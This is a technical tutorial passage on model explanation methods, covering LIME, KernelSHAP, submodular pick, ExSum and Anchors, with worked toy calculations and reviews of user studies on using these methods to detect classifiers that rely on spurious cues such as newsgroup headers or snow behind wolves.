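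A part's Shapley value is the average change in the score when it is added, taken over every possible order of adding the parts one at a time to an empty input. In the toy classifier, "Posting" adds 0.5 if it comes before "Host" and 0.7 if it comes after. Each case occurs in half of the orders, so the value of "Posting" is 0.6. "Host" adds 0 or 0.2, so its value is 0.1, and "God" always adds 0.

Computing these averages directly takes a score for every combination of parts. Lundberg and Lee proved that a weighted regression gives the same values, and this regression is KernelSHAP. Its kernel is

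π(z') = (M − 1) / [C(M, s) · s · (M − s)]

where M is the number of parts, s is the number that the copy keeps, and C(M, s) is the number of ways to choose s parts out of M. The kernel is infinite when s is 0 or M. In practice, this means the regression must satisfy two constraints: the intercept must equal the score with every part off, and the intercept plus all the weights must equal the score of the original.

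For the toy classifier, M is 3, so the six copies with one or two words each get a weight of 2/(3 × 1 × 2) = 1/3. The constraints fix the intercept at 0.2 and make the three word weights add up to 0.7. The solution is 0.6, 0.1 and 0. This can be checked from each copy's error, which is the classifier's score minus the surrogate's. Among the six copies, the errors of the three that contain "Posting" add up to −0.2, and the totals for "Host" and "God" are the same, so moving a little weight from one word to another cannot reduce the squared error. The intercept and word weights add up to the classifier's score for the full text, 0.2 + 0.6 + 0.1 + 0 = 0.9.

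The table compares the three surrogates with the classifier. "God" makes no difference to any of them.

| Words present | Classifier | LIME, equal weights | LIME, very narrow kernel | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Posting" and "Host" | 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| "Posting" only | 0.7 | 0.75 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| "Host" only | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Neither | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

LIME with equal weights and KernelSHAP both give 0.6 and 0.1 because at most two words interact in the toy classifier. If a score rose from 0 to 1 only when three words were all present, LIME with equal weights would give each word 1/4 and KernelSHAP would give each 1/3. Game theorists call the equally weighted result the Banzhaf value.

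With more parts, KernelSHAP's kernel looks very different from LIME's. LIME gives the most weight to copies close to the original, but KernelSHAP gives equally high weight to copies that have lost almost everything. For ten parts, a copy that lacks one part gets a weight of 0.1, as does a copy with only one part left, while a copy with five parts gets about 0.0014. Lundberg and Lee's earlier paper, *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), found in decision-tree experiments that the choice between these kernels strongly affects how non-linear effects are divided among features.

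Lundberg and Lee also compared the methods with people's intuitions. In one task, a sickness score was 5 for a patient with only a fever or only a cough, 2 for a patient with both, and 0 for a patient with neither. People divided a score of 2 between the two symptoms, and their answers agreed more closely with the Shapley values, which are 1 each, than with LIME's weights. A very narrow LIME kernel would give each symptom −3, because curing either one would raise the score from 2 to 5. The Shapley values divide the score reasonably, but someone debugging the model would also want to know about this increase.

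### Random error

LIME and KernelSHAP normally work from a sample of the possible copies, so the weights depend partly on which copies the program draws. Suppose each copy keeps each word with a probability of one half, and the scores scatter around the fitted formula with a standard deviation of 0.3. The standard error of a word's weight is then about 0.6/√n for n copies. With 5,000 copies it is 0.0085, so a weight of 0.1 is clearly distinguishable from noise. With 100 copies it is 0.06, and the same weight could easily be noise.

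Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, ran LIME 100 times on each of several documents. For one post, classified as either electronics or cryptography, LIME chose "crypto", "sternlight" and "netcom" every time. For a post from the atheism and Christianity task, the chosen words could differ between runs, and many were uninformative. The differences between runs are clearer evidence of a problem with LIME than the uninformative words, because the classifier stayed the same and may have relied on those words.

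The same researchers also made artificial data in which the relevant features differed from region to region. In some regions, LIME mostly chose the features that marked the borders between regions and missed those that determined the label within the region. In the case they tried, LIME found the right features when it sampled from an area one-tenth as wide. Running it more times at the original width would not have helped, so agreement between runs does not guarantee a useful explanation.

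The simplest way to reduce random error is to make more queries, but halving the error takes four times as many. Mardaoui and Garreau proved that LIME's weights converge as the number of copies grows, but the number their proof requires grows with the ninth power of the number of distinct words, so doubling the distinct words multiplies it by 512. This guarantee is cautious, and far fewer copies were enough in their experiments. For texts with about 30 distinct words, 100 runs with 5,000 copies each gave weights close to the theoretical ones.

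Other remedies choose the copies more carefully. According to *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations* (2026), earlier methods of this kind reduced LIME's instability but did not eliminate it, because they relied on fixed rules or rules of thumb. The paper instead selects copies for the information they provide and reports the uncertainty of the result. For KernelSHAP, *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement and variance estimation* (2026) avoids submitting the same combination twice and estimates the variance of each value. These estimates of uncertainty help a tester judge whether a weak cue might be an accident of sampling.

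A cheap improvement to KernelSHAP is to submit copies in pairs. Each copy has a partner that keeps exactly the parts the first one lacks. For the toy classifier, the score of a copy minus the score of its partner is always

1.2P + 0.2H − 0.7

The product PH has disappeared because PH − (1 − P)(1 − H) equals P + H − 1. Subtracting the partner's score turns every pairwise interaction into a sum in this way. Halving the remaining coefficients gives the Shapley values 0.6 and 0.1. For a 200-word text, 400 well-chosen queries give every Shapley value exactly if the classifier has no interactions among three or more words.

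*PolySHAP* (Fumagalli, Witter and Musco, 2026) proves more generally that, for any classifier, KernelSHAP with paired copies gives the same estimates as a regression that includes a separate term for every pair of parts. This explains why pairing had worked so well in practice.

Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, replace the linear surrogate with a set of decision trees. They fit the trees to the sampled scores, compute the trees' Shapley values exactly, and then correct those values using the trees' remaining errors. In tests on eight datasets, the error was up to 6.5 times lower than KernelSHAP's. With few queries, the trees fit poorly and KernelSHAP is more accurate. The experiments used 10 to 640 queries per feature, which would be 2,000 to 128,000 queries for a 200-word text.

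### Inputs that nobody would write

Deleting words at random can turn "The movie was bad" into "movie bad". The classifier was trained on ordinary sentences, so its score for the fragment may be a poor guide to how it classifies the original. The score might drop because the missing words mattered, or only because the text no longer looks like a review. Grey patches in an image can cause a similar problem. KernelSHAP is especially prone to it because its kernel gives high weight to copies with almost everything missing.

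*LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) replaces words instead of removing them. A language model keeps some words unchanged and replaces the others to form a fluent sentence. For each explanation, it writes ten sentences meant to keep the predicted label and ten meant to change it. The classifier scores all 20, and a weighted linear fit to the scores gives each word's weight, as in LIME.

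The researchers tested the method on 150 short texts from three tasks: judging sentiment, detecting toxic language and spotting ungrammatical sentences. People had marked the words they thought justified each label. The researchers measured how well each method ranked the marked words above the others, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is the score expected from a random order.

| Task | LIME | LIME-LLM | Integrated Gradients (white-box) |
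|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.510 | 0.681 | 0.665 |
| Toxic language | 0.336 | 0.627 | 0.579 |
| Grammar | 0.255 | 0.598 | 0.540 |

These results are weak evidence about finding superficial cues. Explanations score well in the test when they match people's reasons, but a classifier that relies on a superficial cue does not use those reasons, so an explanation that correctly listed "Posting" would score badly. The researchers also left out every text that the classifier got wrong. The method is designed to replace words that seem likely to matter, such as strong expressions of sentiment, which may leave a meaningless cue in place and hide its effect.

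A simpler remedy is to delete larger units. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) adapts LIME to delete whole sentences, because deleting smaller pieces damages the syntax and adds noise. The remaining sentences stay grammatical, but the explanation can no longer show which word within a sentence mattered.

For tables, the usual approach is to replace missing values with averages or values from other rows. One method draws replacements without regard to the remaining values, which can create impossible rows. The other draws only values that fit the remaining ones, which keeps the rows realistic but can give credit to features that the classifier does not use. Sarpong and Commey (2026) explain in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the two methods agree only when the columns are independent.

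In the toy classifier, for example, suppose half of all posts have both "Posting" and "Host", and the other half have neither. If either word is present, the other is too, so the expected score given either word is 0.9. The average score is 0.55, and the two words split the difference equally, getting 0.175 each. They would get equal shares even if the classifier did not use "Host". For finding out what a classifier relies on, unrealistic rows are often a smaller problem than giving credit to a word it does not use. Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution depends on such choices and that studies should report them.

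### Interactions

A linear surrogate cannot express that "Host" matters only when "Posting" is present. It would give "Host" the same weight of 0.1 if the word always added 0.1 to the score. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest showing the user how well the surrogate matches the classifier on the sampled copies. This helps when the fit is poor, but the fit can be good even when the surrogate misses an interaction. With the copies weighted equally, the toy surrogate accounts for 97% of the variance in the scores.

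PolySHAP deals with this by adding products of parts to KernelSHAP's regression. On the toy classifier, a regression with a term for PH would recover the formula exactly, with 0.5 for "Posting" and 0.2 for the pair. Dividing the 0.2 equally between the two words gives the Shapley values again. Including every pair is difficult because 200 words form 19,900 pairs. Fumagalli and colleagues therefore let the user choose which interactions to include, and found that adding any number of them improved the estimates.

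*SPEX* (2025) assumes that only a few interactions matter and uses methods from signal processing to find them. It can handle inputs with about 1,000 parts, while earlier interaction methods could handle only around 20. On long inputs, it reconstructed the outputs of language models up to 20% better than methods that give each part a single number.

The surrogate doesn't have to be linear. The method in *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) samples more tightly around the input and fits a non-linear model in place of LIME's linear one. It approximated the classifiers more accurately than LIME on every dataset tested, and its results varied less. However, a non-linear surrogate is harder to interpret than a short list of weights.

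### Long documents

LIME has particular trouble with long texts. *Focus-LIME* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants to know which words in a 6,000-word contract led a language model to find a clause on governing law. With 1,000 altered copies, there are far fewer scores than words, and it is hard to identify the few words that matter among the thousands that do not.

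LIME can use a smaller model, which needs less compute, to find the important parts of a long document. It first estimates how much each paragraph affects the small model's answer and keeps the most important paragraphs. It then divides those into sentences and repeats the process until the remaining text is short enough. Finally, LIME makes copies of the full document with different words left out of that text only, and submits them to the model under study.

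To test this, they deleted the words that each method ranked highest and measured how far the probability of the model's answer fell. On yes-or-no questions about contracts, deleting ordinary LIME's top 100 words had no measurable effect on the probability of GPT-4o's answer. Deleting Focus-LIME's top 10 lowered it by 0.22, and deleting the top 100 lowered it by 0.75. Explanations taken entirely from the small model did no better than ordinary LIME. On film reviews averaging 228 words, narrowing the text in a similar way improved the result by 11% overall, so the method helps mostly with very long inputs.

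This is a stronger test than agreement with human judgement because it measures the effect on the model itself. But because the small model guides the early steps, they may discard a paragraph containing a superficial cue that only the large model relies on. A tester looking for unknown cues could run the early steps on the large model instead. In the experiments, narrowing the text without the small model worked about equally well, but it takes more of the expensive queries to the large model.

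### Cues that the parts cannot express

LIME's first step causes the remaining problem. For the model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", greying out some patches leaves plenty of sepia in the others. The score may hardly change, or the weight may spread over the whole picture, and neither result reveals that the model relies on colour. More queries or a better kernel would not help. A similar problem arises with the house style of the Reuters articles.

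The remedy is to choose different parts, since the regression doesn't require them to be words or patches. A tester could add a switch that turns the tint on or off for the whole photograph, and its weight would show how much the classifier depends on the tint. *CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) lets users group the words of a text into parts of their own choosing. Grouping reduces the number of queries and keeps together phrases whose meaning depends on several words. In the paper's user study, people found the resulting explanations more useful than those from two automatic methods.

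To choose such a part, a tester needs some idea of what the cue might be, and a tester who already suspects the tint can test for it directly. Without that suspicion, the tester will probably start with patches and may take the lack of a clear pattern to mean that nothing is wrong.

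## Choosing which predictions to inspect, and whether people then find the flaw

LIME and KernelSHAP explain one prediction at a time, and one explanation is weak evidence about the model's other predictions. The toy classifier of atheist and Christian posts relies on the header word "Posting" for every Atheism label. If a tester explains a post without that word, deleting words doesn't change the score, so every word gets a weight of 0 and the tester doesn't find the flaw.

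Explaining more posts helps, but only slowly if the tester picks them at random. In the real newsgroup data behind the toy example, "Posting" appears in 22% of the training posts, so there is a 23% chance that six random posts would all lack it. For a cue that appeared in only 2% of posts, that chance would be 89%.

### Submodular pick

Ribeiro and colleagues published LIME together with a selection method called submodular pick, and they call the combination SP-LIME. The user sets a budget B, the number of explanations they are willing to read. The method then looks for B documents whose explanations together show as many of the important words as possible.

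LIME first explains every document in the collection. The results go into an explanation matrix W, with one row per document and one column per word. The entry W_ij is the size of word j's weight in the explanation of document i, ignoring its sign, or 0 if the explanation leaves the word out. With n documents, the importance of word j is

I_j = √(W_1j + W_2j + … + W_nj)

Words that account for many predictions get the highest importance, but the square root narrows the differences. A word with four times the total weight of another counts only twice as much. The coverage of a set V of documents is the total importance of the words that its explanations show:

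c(V) = Σ I_j, over every word j with W_ij > 0 for at least one document i in V

Each word counts once, so a document that only repeats words the user has already seen adds nothing.

Suppose LIME gives the following weights for five posts, where "Smith" is the name of a frequent poster:

| Post | "Posting" | "Host" | "Bible" | "Jesus" | "Smith" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
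| 2 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.44 | 0 | 0.19 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Total | 1.44 | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Importance | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Checking every possible set quickly becomes impractical, since there are about 9 × 10^16 ways to choose 6 documents out of 2,000. Submodular pick instead uses a greedy method, adding the document that raises coverage most at each step. Here it starts with post 3, which covers 1.2 + 0.7 = 1.9. It then adds post 1, which raises coverage by 0.6, compared with 0.5 for post 4, 0.4 for post 5 and nothing for post 2. With a budget of two, it stops at a coverage of 2.5, although the best pair, posts 1 and 4, covers 3.0.

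The greedy choice can miss the best set, as it does here, but it always reaches at least 1 − 1/e of the best possible coverage, or about 63%. To see why, let C be the coverage of the best B documents and c the coverage so far. Adding all B of the best documents would bring coverage to at least C. A document never adds more to a large set than to a smaller part of that set, a property called submodularity, so at least one of the B documents must add (C − c)/B or more on its own. The greedy step adds at least that much, so it closes at least 1/B of the remaining gap. After B steps, the gap is at most (1 − 1/B)^B times C, which is less than C/e. *ExplainReduce* (Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki, 2025) gives the exact bound for each budget, which is 75% for two documents and about 67% for six. In the example, the greedy pair reaches 83%.

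The guarantee applies to important words, which may not be the flaws a tester is looking for. In the example, "Smith" appears only with the fourth pick, so a user who inspects three predictions would not see it. Submodular pick is good at showing cues that affect many predictions but may leave out one that affects only a few. It also treats a word as covered however small its weight, so the user may see a cue only in a post where it had little effect on the prediction.

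The method also takes a lot of computation, because LIME has to explain every document before the selection starts. Explaining 2,000 documents at 5,000 queries each takes 10 million queries. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of explanation methods for language models, calls this a major challenge. Images pose another problem, because the fifth patch of one photograph has nothing to do with the fifth patch of another, so the columns of the matrix have no shared meaning. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest comparing patches by features such as colour, but they left this for later work.

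ExplainReduce instead applies the formula from each explanation to other inputs and keeps a few formulas that together imitate the classifier well. On many of the 12 tabular datasets that Seppäläinen and colleagues tried, five formulas did about as well as 500. Explaining a random sample of 500 inputs was usually enough to find good formulas, which would avoid most of the computation needed to explain a whole collection. On the Adult dataset, the chosen formulas did at least as well as those from submodular pick. However, a single linear formula for the whole dataset imitated the classifier better on new rows than even the full set of local explanations, although it was acceptably accurate for only about 60% of rows. The experiments measured how well the formulas imitated the classifier and did not test whether people could use them to find a flaw in it.

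### The newsgroup classifier

The toy classifier is based on a case from the LIME paper. Ribeiro and colleagues took posts about atheism and Christianity from 20 Newsgroups, a collection of messages from online discussion groups. They trained a support vector machine to tell the two apart by the words in each post, and it classified 94% of the held-out posts correctly. LIME's explanation of one prediction included the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. Of the training posts that contained "Posting", 99% were in the Atheism class.

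The held-out posts had the same flaw. Ribeiro's blog post *LIME* (2016) describes a random forest, trained for the same task, that reached 92.4% accuracy on them. "Posting" appeared in almost 20% of these posts, and only two of the posts containing it were about Christianity. The blog post also checks one explanation. The forest gave a post a 0.57 probability of Atheism, and LIME gave weights of 0.14 to "Host" and 0.12 to "NNTP", another header word. Deleting both words brought the probability close to 0.31, as expected from the weights.

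The word "Posting" alone cannot explain the 94% accuracy, since most posts don't contain it. Even without the headers, the classifier learned the names of frequent posters, which wouldn't help with text from elsewhere. A tester who removed only "Posting" would have left much of the problem in place.

The researchers collected 819 web pages about atheism and 819 about Christianity to estimate how the classifier would do on other text. They also trained a second version of the classifier on posts from which they had removed many of the words that would not generalise.

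| Classifier | Accuracy on held-out posts | Accuracy on new web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Random guessing would get 50% of the web pages right, so the original classifier had learned little that was useful there. A developer who went by held-out accuracy would still have chosen the original classifier. The cleaned version also did much worse on the web pages than on the posts. This may be because it still relied on some superficial cues, or because web pages differ from newsgroup posts in length and style, but the experiment can't distinguish between these causes.

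Looking at errors without explanations may not have helped. Ribeiro and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people examined many of a classifier's mistakes on this collection and still missed its serious problems.

### Crowd workers choose and repair a classifier

The researchers then tested whether people could tell from explanations which classifier was better. They recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, who knew the basics of religion but were not machine learning experts. Each worker saw six posts, with up to six words from each classifier's explanation side by side, and chose the classifier they thought would do better in the real world.

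The experiment had four conditions with 100 workers each. Workers saw explanations from either LIME or the greedy method, which repeatedly deletes the most influential word. The posts were chosen either at random or by submodular pick, which the researchers adjusted to alternate between the two classifiers. According to *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, 89% of workers chose correctly with LIME and submodular pick, compared with 75% with LIME and random posts. A 14-point gap would rarely arise by chance in groups of this size. Workers made worse choices with greedy explanations than with LIME under both ways of selecting posts.

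Most workers said they had chosen the classifier that used more meaningful words, so they seem to have used the explanations as intended. But the task was easier than ordinary debugging, because the workers knew that one classifier was better and could compare the two. A tester with a single classifier has to decide whether its word list is bad enough to worry about. The experiment also had no group that saw the posts and predictions without explanations, so it compares ways of explaining but doesn't measure the benefit of having explanations.

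In a further experiment, workers tried to repair the original classifier. Each saw ten posts with ten words per explanation and marked words that the classifier should not use. The researchers deleted the marked words and retrained the classifier. The first round had ten workers and produced ten classifiers. Five new workers examined each of those, which gave 50 classifiers, and a third round gave 250. None of the workers knew that the researchers would test the retrained classifiers on the web pages.

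Accuracy on the web pages improved more with submodular pick than with random posts. Workers removed an average of 200 words per path with submodular pick and 157 with random posts. They largely agreed on which words to delete. At least half of them chose 174 of the 200, and all of them chose 68.

Each round took a worker 3.6 minutes on average, so one path of three rounds took just under 11 minutes. All 310 rounds would have taken about 19 hours, but a developer would need only one path. These figures exclude the time for LIME's queries and for retraining. The repair was possible partly because the classifier's features were individual words, which the researchers could delete.

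### Simulated users

Ribeiro and colleagues also replaced people with simple programs, which let them repeat experiments hundreds of times with a known right answer. In one test, on classifiers of book and DVD reviews, they labeled a random quarter of the features untrustworthy and counted a prediction as untrustworthy if removing those features changed it. Using only the explanation, the simulated user tried to identify these predictions by deleting the untrustworthy words from LIME's linear formula and checking whether the formula's prediction changed.

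On a scale where 100 is perfect, LIME scored between 92 and 97 for recognising trustworthy predictions, depending on the classifier and dataset. A method based on the gradients of an imitation model scored between 82 and 94, the greedy method between 45 and 58, and a random list of words about 15. The scoring rule accounts for part of this gap. Greedy and random lists have no weights, so the simulated user rejected any prediction whose list contained an untrustworthy word. A quarter of the words were untrustworthy, and a random list of ten would avoid them all only about 6% of the time, so the user rejected nearly every prediction explained with a random list.

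The other test simulated a choice between two classifiers that look equally good. The researchers added ten artificial features to the reviews. In the training and validation data, each appeared in 10% of the examples of one class and 20% of the other. In the test data, each appeared in 10% of both, so it no longer helped predict the class. The researchers then trained pairs of random forests, looking for those whose validation accuracies differed by at most 0.1 percentage points but whose test accuracies differed by at least 5 points.

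The simulated user read B explanations for each forest and marked any artificial features it found. It then chose the forest with fewer predictions that depended on the marked features. Over 800 runs, LIME with submodular pick identified the better forest most often. Its advantage over LIME with random selection was largest when the user saw only a few explanations, as expected from the coverage argument. The gradient-based method did little better than guessing.

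These cues were fairly weak, unlike "Posting", so the result shows that LIME can help with less obvious cues. But the simulated user recognised every artificial feature as soon as it appeared, whereas a person would have to judge whether a word such as "Host" or "Smith" was suspicious.

### Huskies and wolves

LIME's best-known example is a classifier that distinguishes wolves from huskies based on snow in the photograph. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately made it bad by choosing 20 training photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They trained a logistic regression on features from an early layer of the Inception image network. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" when there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise.

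The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten photographs with the classifier's predictions. Eight predictions were correct, but the classifier mislabeled a husky on snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told wolves from huskies. They then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations, which showed the image patches that supported each prediction, and answered the same questions. Three evaluators read the answers.

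| Students (out of 27) | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 | 3 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible feature | 12 | 25 |

At least 13 students mentioned snow only after seeing the explanations, and the researchers report that the students were also much more certain about it. But 12 students had already guessed the flaw from ten photographs, and 17 already distrusted the classifier, so the flaw was not well hidden. Snow is also easy for LIME to show, because it fills whole patches of the picture and anyone can recognise it.

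The study had no control group. The same students answered twice, so some might have thought of snow after a second look at the photographs, or because the repeated question suggested that they had missed something. Every student also saw a bad classifier, so the study can't show whether explanations help people find flaws or just make them suspicious of every classifier, including good ones.

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) dealt with some of these problems in a similar task in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*. They recruited 242 participants online and split them among eight groups, each of which saw only one condition. Six groups saw maps from different attribution methods, one saw no explanations, and one saw maps that highlighted eye-catching parts of the photograph without using the classifier. They included the last group to test whether any coloured map would help by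 making people pay more attention.

Participants studied 15 photographs in three sessions and, after each session, predicted the classifier's answers on seven new photographs without explanations. The classifier got half of the photographs wrong, so knowing about dogs and wolves didn't help. After the third session, people who had seen no explanations predicted 62.9% of the answers correctly, compared with 61.4% for those shown the uninformative maps. People shown explanations from Grad-CAM, a white-box method, predicted 84.1% correctly, and those shown explanations from Occlusion, which covers parts of the image and records how the score changes, predicted 78.1%. LIME was not among the six methods tested, but Occlusion works similarly and needs only queries. The result makes it more likely that the explanations caused much of the improvement in the original study.

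The benefit disappeared on a harder task. Colin and colleagues used the same procedure with a standard ImageNet classifier that often confused kit foxes with red foxes, and none of the six methods helped people predict its answers. They suggest that a map shows which parts of an image affect the classifier's answer, but not which features of those parts matter. The cue is obvious when a map highlights snow behind a wolf, but when it highlights the ears of two similar foxes, the viewer still doesn't know whether their shape, size or colour matters.

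### Testing a generalisation with ExSum

After reading a few explanations, people tend to form a general view, such as "the classifier treats header words as signs of atheism". The experiments above mostly tested whether people reached a view that the researchers already knew to be right, but in ordinary debugging nobody knows the right view in advance. *ExSum* (Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah, 2022) provides a way to check such views by turning them into rules and testing the rules on many explanations.

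A rule specifies which words it applies to and the range in which their weights should fall. ExSum, short for "explanation summary", then measures three properties:

- **Coverage:** the share of all words in the explanations to which the rule applies.
- **Validity:** how often the weights of those words fall within the range.
- **Sharpness:** how narrow the range is. A rule that allows any weight between −1 and 1 may always be valid, but it is useless.

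Suppose a tester uses KernelSHAP to explain the toy classifier's predictions for three posts, sees a weight of 0.1 for "Host" each time, and concludes that "Host" always raises the score for Atheism. The collection has 1,000 posts with "Host", of which 700 also contain "Posting". "Host" has a weight of 0.1 in those 700 and 0 in the other 300, so the rule's validity is 70%. Three random posts with "Host" would all support the rule 34% of the time. If the tester limits the rule to posts that also contain "Posting", validity rises to 100% but coverage falls.

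Rules can also reveal patterns that someone reading individual explanations would miss. MIT's *Unpacking black-box models* describes a classifier of film reviews in which negative words had sharper effects than positive ones, which surprised the researchers. Zhou suggests that reviewers may soften their criticism to be polite.

This kind of checking takes more work than reading six explanations, because the tester has to write the rules and needs explanations for many inputs to test them on. ExSum also compares a rule with the explanations rather than with the classifier itself. If a narrow LIME kernel gives two duplicate header words a weight of 0 each, a rule that header words have no effect would be fully valid by ExSum's measure but wrong about the classifier.

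## Anchors: rules that are enough to fix a prediction

A list of LIME weights explains one prediction, but it doesn't show which other inputs the explanation applies to. Ribeiro and colleagues illustrate this with a neural network that classifies the sentiment of reviews. It labels "This movie is not bad" as positive, and LIME gives "not" a positive weight. Someone who read only that explanation might expect "not" to count in a film's favour elsewhere, but in a review containing "not" and "good", "not" pushes the network towards a negative label.

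Anchors searches for a reliable generalisation and presents it as the explanation, whereas ExSum tests one that a person has already made. An anchor is an if-then rule whose conditions are enough to keep the prediction the same, almost regardless of the rest of the input. For the two reviews, the rules are "if 'not' and 'bad' are present, predict positive" and "if 'not' and 'good' are present, predict negative". If a review lacks one of a rule's words, the rule doesn't apply, so the user knows not to rely on it.

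The idea first appeared in a workshop paper, *Nothing Else Matters* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016). In one example, a model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. For one person, the whole explanation was that the model almost always predicts $50,000 or less for people with no education beyond high school.

### Precision and coverage

Let x be the original input and f(x) its label. A rule A is a list of conditions that x meets, such as "contains 'not'". D is the procedure for making altered copies of x, and D(z|A) produces only copies z that meet the conditions. The precision of the rule is the share of those copies that keep the original label:

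prec(A) = P(f(z) = f(x)), with z drawn from D(z|A)

Its coverage is the share of all altered copies that meet the conditions:

cov(A) = P(z meets A), with z drawn from D(z)

A rule is an anchor if its precision is at least τ, which Ribeiro and colleagues set to 0.95. There are usually too many possible copies to compute precision exactly, so the method estimates it from a sample and requires

P(prec(A) ≥ τ) ≥ 1 − δ

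with δ = 0.05 in their experiments. The 0.95 allows the label to change in one altered copy out of 20, while δ limits the risk that the sample made a poor rule look good. If several rules qualify, the method prefers the one with the highest coverage. A rule that lists every part of the input always has a precision of 1, so some anchor always exists, but a rule like that applies to almost nothing else.

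The toy classifier labels a post Atheism exactly when it contains "Posting". In this example, the post contains "Posting", "Host" and "God", and each altered copy keeps each word outside the rule with probability one half.

| Words the rule requires | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 1 |
| "Posting" | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| "Host" | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| "God" | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| "Posting" and "Host" | 1.0 | 0.25 |

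The anchor is "Posting". Adding "Host" would halve the coverage without improving the precision. LIME with equal weights gave "Host" a weight of 0.1 because the word raises the score, but Anchors leaves it out because it never changes the label.

An anchor shows that a cue is enough for the prediction, but not that it is necessary. The earlier classifier predicts Atheism if a post contains "Posting", "Host" or both. Either word alone has a precision of 1.0, but the method returns only one of them. If it returns "Posting" and a developer deletes that word from every post, the classifier will still rely on "Host".

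### How the search works

Most texts have too many possible rules for the method to test them all. In its simplest form, the search starts from an empty rule, which applies to every copy. It makes one candidate for each condition it could add, estimates the precision of each and keeps the most precise. It repeats this step until a rule passes the threshold. In the toy case, it compares "Posting", "Host" and "God", picks "Posting" and stops.

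Most of the computation goes into comparing candidate rules. Ribeiro and colleagues treat this comparison as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler trying to find which of several slot machines pays best in as few pulls as possible. Each candidate rule is a machine, and each query to the classifier is a pull. The reward is 1 if the classifier gives the altered copy the original label and 0 if it doesn't.

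An existing algorithm, KL-LUCB, decides which candidates to sample. It keeps a confidence interval for each candidate's precision. In every round, it submits one copy for the candidate with the highest average so far and one for whichever other candidate has the highest upper limit. It stops when that upper limit is no more than a small tolerance above the first candidate's lower limit. Ribeiro and colleagues set the tolerance to 0.1. Poor candidates drop out of contention early, so the algorithm uses few queries on them.

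The winning rule must still pass the 0.95 threshold. If its confidence interval includes 0.95, the method submits more copies until the interval lies entirely above or below it. A borderline rule takes many more copies than a very reliable one. With a simple 95% confidence limit, 59 copies that all keep the label are enough to show that precision exceeds 0.95, but a rule with an observed precision of 0.96 would need about 2,700. KL-LUCB needs more than this because it checks the results repeatedly, and each check adds another chance of error.

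A search that keeps only one rule at each step can't undo a bad choice. Two words may have little effect separately but fix the prediction together. The full method therefore uses a beam search, which keeps the ten best rules at each length and tries to extend all of them. It returns the rule with the highest coverage among those that pass the threshold. It also drops any rule with lower coverage than the best anchor found so far, because adding conditions can't increase coverage. Each explanation in the 2018 paper took between a few seconds and a few minutes.

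### Reading a rule as a bug report

An anchor suggests a flaw when it leaves out something that ought to matter. Ribeiro and colleagues asked a system that answers questions about pictures, "What animal is featured in this picture?" It answered "dog", and the anchor was the single word "What". The system gave the same answer when they replaced "animal" with "floor" and when they asked, "What toenail is paired in this flowchart?" The anchor leaves out "animal", so the system was not really answering the question.

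*Nothing Else Matters* gives two similar examples from another picture. A system answered "banana" to almost any question containing "What", including what the ground was made of. It answered "2" to almost any question containing "many", whether about bananas, people, zebras or planes. A simple language model trained on real questions generated these altered questions, so most of them read naturally. This makes the answers stronger evidence than answers to nonsensical questions.

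A rule can also reveal a flaw by including something that shouldn't matter. For a model that predicts whether people released from prison will be arrested again, one anchor for "re-arrested" covered unmarried black men with one to five earlier offences whose crime was not against property. Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that using the model in bail decisions would be unfair. The rule is good evidence that race and sex deserve investigation, but it doesn't measure the effect of either, because a condition that helped early in the search can become unnecessary once the search has added others. To test whether race matters here, a tester could change only the race in rows that match the rule and see how often the prediction changes.

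Anchors can also be reassuring. A part-of-speech tagger labeled "play" as a noun in "I went to a play yesterday", and the anchor was that the previous word is a determiner, such as "a" or "the", which is close to the reason a grammar teacher would give.

For images, the conditions are patches that must stay in place. Ribeiro and colleagues kept the patches in the rule and covered the rest with parts of another picture. An anchor for "beagle" consisted of several parts of the dog. With those parts in place, the Inception network was more than 90% confident in "beagle" even when the animal was underwater, in the sky or attached to a human body. In the workshop paper, the network still recognised a zebra without a head or four legs. People would consider such features essential, but whether a rule should include them depends on the use. Leaving them out matters little in a photo-sorting program,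 which is unlikely to be given a picture of a beagle with a human body. An anchor made of background patches, such as snow behind a wolf, would be more worrying.

### Simulated users and students

Ribeiro and colleagues first tested anchors on simulated users, with datasets on income, re-arrest and loans. They trained a logistic regression, a set of 400 boosted trees and a small neural network on each dataset. The simulated user applied an explanation of one row to new rows.

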